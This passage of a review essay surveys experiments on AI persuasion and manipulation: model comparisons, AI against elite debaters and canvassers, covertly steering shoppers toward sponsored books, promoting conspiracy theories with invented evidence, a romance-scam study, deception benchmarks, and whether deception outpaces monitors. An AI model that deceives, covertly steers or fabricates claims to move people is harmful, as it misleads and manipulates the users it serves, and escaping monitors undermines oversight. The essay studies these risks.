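Comparing older and newer models from the same developer removes some of these differences. The participants and instructions changed between the two experiments, but both included Grok 4, so it can serve as a baseline. The table below subtracts Grok 4's effect from every other model's effect for the two positions that models argued in both experiments.

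| Older and newer model | Lead over Grok 4 in August (points): immigration, minimum wage | Lead over Grok 4 in November (points): immigration, minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.6, 3.2 | 12.3, 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 0.2, −1.0 | 3.4, 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 | 2.1, 1.4 | 6.1, 3.2 |

The newer model had the bigger lead in all six comparisons, which supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion better than the overall ranking does, but still not strongly. Most of the increases are small compared with their margins of error, and the six comparisons are not independent, because an unusually bad result for Grok 4 in November would enlarge every lead. Grok 4 also wrote about 11% less per conversation in November than in August, while Claude and Gemini wrote more. All the November participants, but not all the August ones, had started on the opposite side,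 so a persuasive model had more people to convert in November.

Combining results from different research teams doesn't settle the question. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found that model choice did not significantly explain why results differed between studies. But it included only 12 estimates from 7 studies, and model choice, conversation type and topic together explained about 82% of the variation. With so few studies, it is hard to tell which of the three was responsible.

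Much less evidence compares models on manipulation specifically. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), people asked for everyday advice from a model that had a hidden incentive to steer them. Their beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points with GPT-4o and 15.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These averages include movement in either direction, so they don't measure how well the models steered people towards the hidden goal. Only 115 people talked with Gemini, so the true difference between the two models could easily be several points.

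Developers also publish some manipulation results when they release a model. Akbulut and colleagues expanded on results that Google first reported in the Gemini 3 Pro model card, the technical document that accompanied the release. These results cover only one model, so they don't show whether manipulation increases with capability.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models in these trials, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, in a series of experiments that ended in May 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model, and Anthropic's models also led in Chen and colleagues' research. However, the models lost their advantage over expert humans when the researchers made them write as slowly and briefly as people do, so better models may owe some of their lead to writing faster and at greater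 length.

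## Experiments setting AI against skilled human persuaders

Comparing models with each other can't show how they compare with skilled human persuaders. Most early experiments that gave AI and people the same task used human persuaders with no special skill, and they produced conflicting results. Hölbling and colleagues combined seven such studies, with 17,422 participants, and found almost no difference on average. AI was ahead by 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that lead is half a point.

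This average is a poor guide to current models, because the search for studies ended in May 2025 and five of the twelve estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. About three-quarters of the variation in results reflected real differences between the studies. AI seemed to do better in conversations than in single messages, once the researchers adjusted for topic and model. But the same analysis ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe and may be another result of having so few studies.

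### Opponents without special training

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven studies, reports 600 short debates in which 900 people argued randomly assigned sides against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents, both human and AI, received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that a participant would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher against GPT-4 with these details than against a human without them. When GPT-4 lacked the details, the odds were 22% higher, but the confidence interval ran from −16% to 77%, so it may have had no advantage.

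The original paper concluded that personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that conclusion after finding a calculation error. The corrected *p*-value for the difference between GPT-4 with and without the details is .07, not .04. This result fits better with the larger British experiments, in which personalisation hardly helped.

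The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of these debates. Its human opponents wrote longer texts, so GPT-4 didn't win by writing more.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct answers on a ten-question quiz. A persuader in a chat window argued for one of the two possible answers to each question, and had to argue for the wrong one on a random selection of questions. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

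People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. When the persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose by 12.2 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 7.8 points with a human. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 15.1 points with Claude, about twice the 7.8-point drop with a human.

Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human's, but the lead fell by roughly a point per question, to about 4 points by the tenth. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, they followed its later advice 61% of the time, down from 73%. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. This looks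 like the vigilance that Mercier describes, and it would be a problem for any manipulator dealing with the same person repeatedly.

Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek v3, which was not significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders overall but was better at arguing for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because the human results came from the earlier experiment. Claude's results are also harder to interpret because it wrote about 70 words per question, while the humans wrote 14. When the researchers analysed several features of the text together, the amount of text didn't significantly explain Claude's advantage, but its use of words like "completely" and "totally" explained part of it.

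### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

Neither of the previous experiments chose its human persuaders for their skill. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tried to give the human persuaders the best possible chance against AI. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with a total of 18,978 conversations with 6,923 British participants.

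In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten policies, such as keeping the monarchy or legalising assisted suicide. They then chatted by text with a person or a model, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The researchers did not tell them which it was. The control group talked with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The researchers told the persuading models to rely on facts and evidence, the approach that had worked best in the earlier British experiments.

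The human persuaders came from four sources:

- **Random laypeople** were 132 ordinary members of Prolific, a website that recruits people for research.
- **Selected laypeople** came from a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants, who held 9,475 conversations over three weeks. The researchers invited roughly the top 10%, and 87 took part.
- **Professional canvassers** were 19 employees of a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public in their careers.
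- **Elite debaters** were 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international debating competition. Four were world champions. They voted on which policies everyone would discuss, and received three weeks' notice and pay for about eight hours of research.

Everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected laypeople and the debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, so someone two-thirds as persuasive as the AI would earn £10.

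| Persuader | Hourly pay | Persuasive effect (points) | 95% interval | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | 4.7 | 3.3 to 6.1 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 6.9 | 5.4 to 8.5 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | £24 | 7.2 | 5.8 to 8.7 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 8.3 | 6.8 to 9.7 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | £30 | 9.7 | 7.7 to 11.8 | 4.1 |
| AI | | about 13.9 | | |

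The AI figure is an average for the first two experiments. The leads over the uncoached groups come from an analysis that also includes the third experiment, and they imply a slightly lower AI figure of about 12.9. With either figure, AI beat every group by a clear margin. It was also ahead on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

The most surprising result is that the canvassers, despite years of professional experience, did no better than amateurs who had won a place through the tournament. But canvassers normally work in person, and some of their skill may lie in their voice, expression or choice of whom to approach, none of which helps in a text chat.

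For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person. At any point in an old transcript, they could see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. Eight hours is a short time to change a style the debaters had practised for nine years on average, so longer training might achieve more.

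### Slowing the AI down

In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. To find out how much this difference mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a constrained version of the AI to the second experiment, in four steps:

1. They set targets close to the debaters' averages, of 51 words and 92 seconds per message.
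2. They delayed each of the AI's messages by a random time centred on the target.
3. They instructed the models to write short messages. Because models follow such instructions only loosely, the researchers adjusted the requested length every day. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already complete, the next day's target is (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*). For example, a model that had averaged 57 words over the first 40% of its conversations would get a new target of (51 − 0.4 × 57) / 0.6 = 47 words.
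4. They compared the constrained AI with the unconstrained AI and with the coached debaters.

The constrained AI and the coached debaters tied, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unconstrained AI beat the constrained version by 4.2 points.

The constraint changed both length and speed, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. Length seems more likely, because the two sides had to take turns and could send at most ten messages each, so replying faster did not let the AI fit in more text. Speed might still have helped by keeping participants interested.

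The chat software also slowed the human persuaders, who could not copy and paste, or type while waiting for a reply. Outside the experiment, a campaigner with a file of prepared answers could send 300 words almost as quickly as a model.

Participants rated the constrained AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they learned from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by roughly half as much. This suggests that the constraint mainly reduced the information people received.

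Claim density fell too, from about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the logarithm of claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and people. They conclude that AI's advantage comes largely from how much information it delivers.

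However, a simple version of that explanation doesn't easily account for the tie. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that the coached debaters made about 4.6. The constrained AI made 12 and persuaded no better. Between the two versions of the AI, each doubling of claims went with an extra 2.6 points of persuasion. At that rate, debaters who made 4.6 claims should have moved opinion by about 6 points, but they moved it by 9.7. Their claims seem to have been more persuasive individually, perhaps because they chose them better or responded more closely to what the other person had written. The R² of 0.89 between group averages is also weaker evidence than it seems, because anything that increases with the length of a conversation would produce a similar correlation.

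### Intelligence or throughput?

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) calls the results "definitive" in issue 462 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, and attributes the tie to "artificial constraints" on the AI. This is reasonable for predicting what AI will do in practice, since nobody running a campaign would make a model wait 92 seconds before replying. But throughput is a separate advantage from intelligence, so the constrained condition is better evidence on whether intelligence brings persuasive skill.

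The constrained AI kept all of its knowledge and reasoning ability. If those made it more persuasive per word than the best available people, it should have beaten the coached debaters, but it did not. The result does not rule out an advantage of up to 1.6 points, which is small compared with the unconstrained AI's 4.1-point lead.

But by limiting the AI's output, the researchers probably also removed some of the benefit of its capability. Fast output doesn't persuade people unless it is relevant, and the weaker models in the earlier experiment on written messages had no measurable effect when they failed to stick to the task. Even with unlimited typing speed, a person would soon run out of things to say. To make 37 relevant claims about the state pension age and fit them to someone's objections, a model needs wide knowledge and a good grasp of the conversation.

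The constrained AI also outperformed ordinary people, which again suggests that throughput doesn't fully explain AI's persuasiveness. It moved opinion by roughly 9.7 points, about twice the 4.7 points of the random laypeople, who also wrote at human speed. These figures come from two different experiments, and the laypeople had less reason to try hard, but the gap is large. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 did at least as well as ordinary people while writing less.

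The experiment varied throughput while holding capability fixed, so it does not show whether a more intelligent persuader is more effective in the same fifty words. Testing that would require comparing weaker and stronger models at the same throughput.

### Did any individual beat the AI?

A group's average could hide a few exceptional individuals, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because the coached debaters had separate estimates from before and after coaching. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

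Individual estimates are very noisy. Each debater in the first experiment had only about 18 conversations. If the standard deviation of opinion change between conversations were 20 points (an invented figure), the average over 18 conversations would have a standard error of 4.7 points, which is more than the gap between the debaters and the AI. To reduce the error, the researchers pulled each estimate towards its group's average, but this also makes extreme results rare. When they repeated the analysis without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's at the 5% level. If every persuader had been as good as the AI, about 16 would have been expected by chance.

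The between-persuader spread was surprisingly small.

| Group | Spread (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 0 | Direct estimate, which the researchers replaced with 0.7 |
| Selected laypeople | about 2.1 | Implied by a 0.09% chance that a new member of the group would beat the AI |
| All groups combined | 0.7 | Direct estimate |

The 0.09% figure for selected laypeople assumes a normal distribution, in which that share of people score more than 3.1 standard deviations above the average. The group's average was 6.7 points below the AI, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. No other group was more likely to produce someone who could beat the AI.

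An estimate of zero for the debaters means chance could account for all the differences between them. They may still have differed in skill. They had also passed through similar competitions, so this may be another case of range restriction, like the narrow range of IQ among a company's staff.

The tournament gives a rough check on the combined figure. In a normal distribution, the top tenth of people average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is 0.7 points, a tournament that identified the top tenth perfectly would have selected people only 1.2 points more persuasive than average, but the selected laypeople were 2.5 points ahead of the random ones. Either ordinary people vary more than the 0.7 figure implies, or the selected group's higher pay, advance notice and 13 practice conversations helped. Any extrapolation from exceptional people to a superhuman persuader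 depends heavily on the size of this spread.

### Donations

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from the firm AppcoUK. The canvassers knew the cause well, since their firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

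In an earlier version of the paper, Claude increased the average donation by 17.2 pence out of the £1 compared with a conversation about something else, and the canvassers increased it by 6.4 pence. The latest version gives a gain of 14.7 pence for the AI. The earlier version's estimate that Claude was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers is very uncertain, because the interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0.0 to 12.8 pence. The 10.8 pence difference between the two is more reliable, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1 pence.

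Claude persuaded more people to donate than the canvassers did, and its donors gave more. Participants also rated Claude higher on all seven tactics the researchers asked about, including six it had not been told to use. The largest difference was in helping people form a plan to donate. These ratings may partly reflect a general impression, since someone who enjoyed the conversation might rate everything about it more highly.

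There was no constrained AI in this experiment, so we don't know whether Claude would have beaten the canvassers at human speed.

### Months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all participants to a follow-up survey, typically 10 months after the conversations in the first two experiments and about 5 months after those in the last two. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 bonus, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

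The researchers had not planned this survey in advance, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who ignore it. Even so, the decay is so large that a single conversation seems a poor way to change someone's politics permanently. The decay would not matter to a manipulator who needs one immediate action, such as sending a payment or revealing a password, but one who needs lasting loyalty would have to keep talking to the person. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

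### Text, strangers and small stakes

All the conversations were written, which suits a language model better than a canvasser. People might do better face to face, where they can use their voice, reputation and sympathy for the listener. The researchers cite recent experiments that found only a small advantage for video over text in political messages, and no gain from adding high-quality listening to video conversations. These results make it less likely that speech alone would close the gap between people and AI, but they don't cover courtrooms or negotiations.

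The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked with. Friends, doctors and local politicians start with trust that no debater could build in 14 minutes, so AI may not be more persuasive than they are.

Participants were paid about £12 an hour. Outside an experiment, most people would not read several 300-word messages from a stranger about the two-child benefit cap. AI's long replies helped it in the experiment, but they might drive away someone who was free to leave.

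The experiments measured persuasion in general, and the main instruction to the AI was to provide information. Some models' claims were more accurate on average than the human persuaders', while others' were far less accurate, so AI's lead in persuasion doesn't show that it is better at manipulation. The stakes were also low, because participants lost at most £1, which went to a charity. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about getting people to act against their own interests therefore remains untested.

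## Experiments on manipulation, deception and costly action

In some experiments, the AI has a hidden goal, argues for something false, or tries to get people to act rather than just agree. These experiments are closer to the threat model than debates about policy are, but they still involve small sums and easily reversed choices.

### Manipulative cues and their results

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant did one of three tasks:

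- In the policy task, the model argued for or against a measure such as live facial recognition by the police. Participants could then sign a petition and give part of their bonus to a campaign group, which the researchers had invented.
- In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary £1,000 (or a similar sum in dollars or rupees) between a safe fund and a risky one while the model promoted one of them. They could then invest a small bonus and ask to see a financial adviser.
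- In the health task, they chose between two invented supplements. They could then give up part of their bonus for a trial supply and ask to see a health adviser.

About a third of the participants only read the one-sided cards, and the rest talked with one of the two versions of Gemini, with or without instructions to use manipulative cues. The table below gives the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers people who began opposed to the goal, and "firmer view" covers people who began neutral or in favour and moved at least halfway to full agreement.

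| Outcome | Cards | Model without manipulative instructions | Model with manipulative instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: firmer view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: firmer view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
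| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: firmer view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had much more effect than the cards in finance, somewhat more in policy and little in health. The manipulative instructions made a statistically significant difference to only three of the twelve outcomes: firmer views in finance, and both measures of belief in health. They made no significant difference to any of the six actions.

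The largest gap between the two versions was 14 points, for changing sides in the health task, but it is hard to attribute to manipulation alone. The version without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards, and participants rated it repetitive and not very knowledgeable. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health may have made its conversation dull. The cards were also unusually persuasive in this task, possibly because they looked like reviews from other users.

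Akbulut and colleagues conclude that there is "no clean mapping" between how often a model attempts manipulation and how often it succeeds. In the policy task, the instructions more than tripled the share of responses with a manipulative cue but didn't significantly change any outcome. Beliefs changed less when responses appealed to fear or guilt, and more when they maligned other groups or cast doubt on other sources. A total count of cues therefore combines some that may help with others that may backfire.

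These correlations don't show that appeals to guilt put people off, because the model may have used them when someone was already resisting. The counts are also uncertain because another language model made them. It agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples but with human raters on only 57% of deliberately difficult ones.

The results may not apply everywhere, even for Gemini 3 Pro, since outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

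### Signing a petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured what people did as well as what they thought. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to get each participant to sign a real petition, for example on nuclear disarmament or pig welfare. The researchers told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. To sign the petition, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind it.

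Talking with a persuasive model raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second, compared with a conversation about something unrelated. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organisation 8 pence more of their bonus. They made only 2.3 more clicks in a tedious task that earned the organisation 3 pence a click, up to £3.

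Different models did best at changing attitudes and at getting signatures. The correlation between the two effects was .05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and .18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but was the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures, which let the model combine all the others, raised signing by 23.7 points.

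Correlations based on so few conditions are very imprecise. With 15 conditions, an observed correlation of .05 is compatible with a true correlation from about −.5 to .55, and with eight conditions, an observed .18 is compatible with about −.6 to .8. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, so chance could easily hide a real relationship.

Better evidence that attitudes and actions work differently is that attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while signing rose mostly among people who did. The models were largely getting sympathisers to act, which campaigners call mobilisation. A laboratory assistant who would refuse to help if he understood what the samples were for is not a sympathiser, so a 19.7-point rise in signatures is weak evidence of how easily a model could recruit him.

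The difference also matters when comparing AI with skilled humans, because the finding that AI outperforms them by supplying more information comes from experiments on attitudes and may not hold for actions. Claude's win over the canvassers in the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues is more relevant to actions than its win over the debaters.

### Hidden advertising

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether models could steer shoppers without their noticing. Each of 2,012 American readers of e-books chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly made one in five of the books on display "sponsored", so a participant who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

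| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with a model told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with a model told to promote them secretly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

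The detection score is the average share of correct answers when participants named the books they thought the system had favoured. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. The warning and labels didn't significantly reduce the number who chose sponsored books. Hiding the model's purpose did reduce it, but about twice as many people still chose a sponsored book as would be expected by chance.

The models rarely invented facts about the books. Their success was mostly associated with adding caveats about the other books or describing them without enthusiasm, which a shopper can't detect by checking individual claims. This is much like the salesman who mentions only the trials in which his supplement worked. Because the shoppers didn't know whom the model was working for, it comes closer to manipulation than most of the political experiments do.

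However, most participants didn't care much about the choice. When the researchers offered them $1 for their book, only 30% to 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the conditions. It is much easier to influence someone's choice between two novels he would swap for a dollar than his decisions about his pension. The participants had also agreed to take part in studies that might involve deception, which could have made them more suspicious than ordinary shoppers.

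Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models they tested, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2. They infer that current leading models generally share the ability to steer shoppers. But only about 80 people talked with each model in each condition, so the experiment would usually have missed differences smaller than about 15 percentage points. This makes it a weak test of whether capability matters.

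### False beliefs

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. According to automated fact-checking, 91% of the theories were false.

A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for it, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The standard version was about as persuasive, shifting belief by 11.9 and 12.9 points respectively. On average, arguing for the truth was no more persuasive than arguing against it, but it produced more large shifts. With the version without safeguards, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, compared with 7%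 when it argued in favour.

In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate information. It then raised belief by only 4.6 points when asked to argue for a theory, but still lowered it by 11.0 when asked to argue against one. The increase was smaller partly because the model sometimes refused to argue for the theory. When it did argue for the theory, the effect was about 64% of its size without the instruction. False statements therefore seem to account for roughly a third of the model's effect when promoting these theories. Some of the remaining two-thirds was also dishonest, because the model still led people towards a false conclusion by choosing which true facts to mention.

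These results appear to conflict with the *Levers* experiments, in which telling a model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive. The topics may explain the difference. There are plenty of true arguments on both sides of a tax policy, but few for the idea that aircraft spray chemicals to control people's behaviour, so lying would make a model's case for the conspiracy theory more persuasive than it would make a case about tax.

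The fourth experiment used four newer models and gave them explicit permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | Attempted to do so | Claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Three of the models raised belief more than the standard GPT-4o had, and for Claude and Grok the margins of error don't overlap with GPT-4o's. This is some of the better evidence that newer models are better at misleading people, though it compares separate groups of participants. The same three models were also better than GPT-4o at arguing against the theories, so they seem to be better at persuasion in general. Of the three, Claude had the largest effect and made the fewest false claims.

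GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, so its result reflects its training and not its skill.

People who came to believe a theory were hardly more willing to spread it. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post and say how likely they would be to share it. No model significantly increased the proportion who would publish a post in favour of the theory, though Claude and Grok came close, with increases of almost 9 percentage points. When a model corrected the false claims straight afterwards, participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But a real manipulator wouldn't provide a correction, and people who had held the new belief for months might be harder to talk out of it.

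### Fraud

Evidence on fraud is much thinner. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a 2025 study of romance scams, 22 participants thought they were texting with two people, but one was a language model. They trusted the model significantly more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human's. Those percentages represent about ten people and four people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

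The participants had volunteered to talk with both partners, whereas a fraudster has to win over strangers who didn't ask to be contacted. The experiment suggests that AI could do some of a fraudster's work. It doesn't show that more intelligence would make AI better at fraud, because it compared one AI system with human operators, not weaker models with stronger ones.

### Willingness to deceive

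Studies that compare many models usually use software in place of a human target, because this is cheap and puts nobody at risk. Many of these studies measure how often models deceive or manipulate, which is closer to measuring their tendency to manipulate than their skill at it.

*CogManip* (2026) used an AI judge to score 13 models for manipulative behaviour in 1,000 scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek v3.2 scored clearly higher than the rest. They were also among the five models with the highest general ratings on Arena, a leaderboard based on which answers people prefer. The fifth, GPT-5.4, had the second-highest Arena rating but wasn't among the four that scored highest for manipulation. The paper suggests from this pattern that greater capability may increase the risk of manipulation, but the pattern could equally reflect how a few companies train their models.

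*DecepEval* (2026) supports the second explanation. It compared how often models deceived under neutral conditions and under conditions meant to induce deception. More capable models generally deceived less under inducement when using software tools, but they deceived slightly more in programming tasks. In long tasks, deception rates were often too close to 100% for capability to make a visible difference. Claude models also deceived more under inducement than GPT models of similar programming ability, so capability can't fully explain how often models deceive.

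### Bargaining

When models negotiate with each other, the price measures their success, since a lower price benefits the buyer at the seller's expense. Results are mixed on whether better models get better deals. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), models with more parameters won larger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that better models got better deals within Google's Gemini series, but that there was no consistent trend across all the models tested.

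A third experiment, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), had models bargain over supplies for a shop. More capable buyers tended to reach balanced deals and didn't capture a larger share of the profit. When the researchers tripled the profit at stake, the strongest model's share stayed about the same, while two cheaper models took a larger share as buyers.

A model that proposes an even split may be unable to get more, or its training may have made it inclined to be fair. Final prices don't show which explanation is right, or whether a negotiator used deception. A tactic that works on another model might also fail on a person.

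### Deceiving and detecting

Social deduction games test deceptive skill more directly. In Mafia, for example, a secret minority tries to eliminate the other players, who discuss whom to suspect and then vote. The minority wins partly by lying well, and the lies don't harm anyone.

Very weak models do badly at games with hidden roles. *SocialGym* (2026) ranks ten models on 18 games using Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses. A player 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time. The six best models had higher ratings in games with hidden roles than in games with full information, while the four smallest had lower ones. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smallest, was rated 102 points lower in games with hidden roles. In negotiation, nine of the ten models were within 27 points of each other, so the strongest of the nine should beat the weakest only about 54% of the time.

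This fits a threshold curve, in which a model needs a certain level of ability before it can deceive at all. *Four Bridges* (2026) cites Hagendorff (2024), who found that the ability to understand and create false beliefs appeared in models of GPT-4's generation, which also suggests a threshold. Deceptive skill may still improve above such a threshold. According to *Lies We Can See* (2026), an earlier study by O'Gara found that stronger models deceived more effectively because they were more persuasive in discussion.

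Rankings from these games are not very stable. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) scored models at deception in a small version of Mafia, then changed the prompt and the length of the game. The new scores correlated with the original ones at only about .5. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) studied 1,100 games of *Among Us*, in which impostors hide among a spaceship's crew. Models mostly gave vague answers instead of telling outright lies, and deception rarely helped them win.

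Researchers disagree about whether models improve faster at deceiving or at detecting deception. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports that skill at Mafia rose roughly in line with a model's general Elo rating, both for the deceiver and for the villagers who try to detect it, but rose more steeply for the villagers. Curvo (2025), in *The Traitors*, suggests that deception may improve faster. *WOLF* (2025), a review and test of such games, describes several in which models lied convincingly but were poor at spotting lies.

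These findings don't necessarily contradict each other, because a model can be worse at detection than at deception even if its detection is improving faster. The Mafia result also comes from games with five villagers and one deceiver. If the same model plays all five villagers, any improvement helps five players at once, which could make detection appear to improve faster than it does.

How much these rates matter depends on who is trying to detect the deception. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each 100-point gain in a model's general rating adds 20 points to its skill at deceiving and 30 to its skill at detecting. If a deceiver and an AI system that monitors it both gain 300 points, the deceiver falls 30 points further behind. But a person without such a monitor doesn't improve when a new model comes out, so against that person the deceiver gains the full 60 points. Games between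 models can't show how much those 60 points would matter, because they don't measure how well the same lies work on people. Even *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026), which set out to compare models' deception with that of human players, used GPT-4 Turbo to guess who was lying.

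## Observations of AI influence outside the laboratory

Researchers recruited nearly everyone in these experiments and usually paid them to read what the model wrote. Outside the laboratory, a persuader first has to get someone's attention. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that the large effects found in the laboratory don't appear outside it. His claim covers only politics and social media, and much of his evidence comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026.

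### The midterm elections

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 election cycle. It estimates at least $187 million for 2026. More than 90% of that money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thinks the ads failed partly because they were often absurd, such as one that showed four left-wing politicians in bronze armour plotting inside a Trojan horse.

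Tadepalli also points out that the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If the ads had won votes late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted.

This is weak evidence about how persuasive AI is. Nobody assigned the ads at random, so we don't know how these candidates would have done without them. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, such as misjudging who will vote, and a poll taken after an ad has run already includes some of its effect. AI-made video ads also can't answer a viewer's objections, as models can in a conversation, though AI does make ads cheaper to produce. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) cites an ad maker who says that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000.

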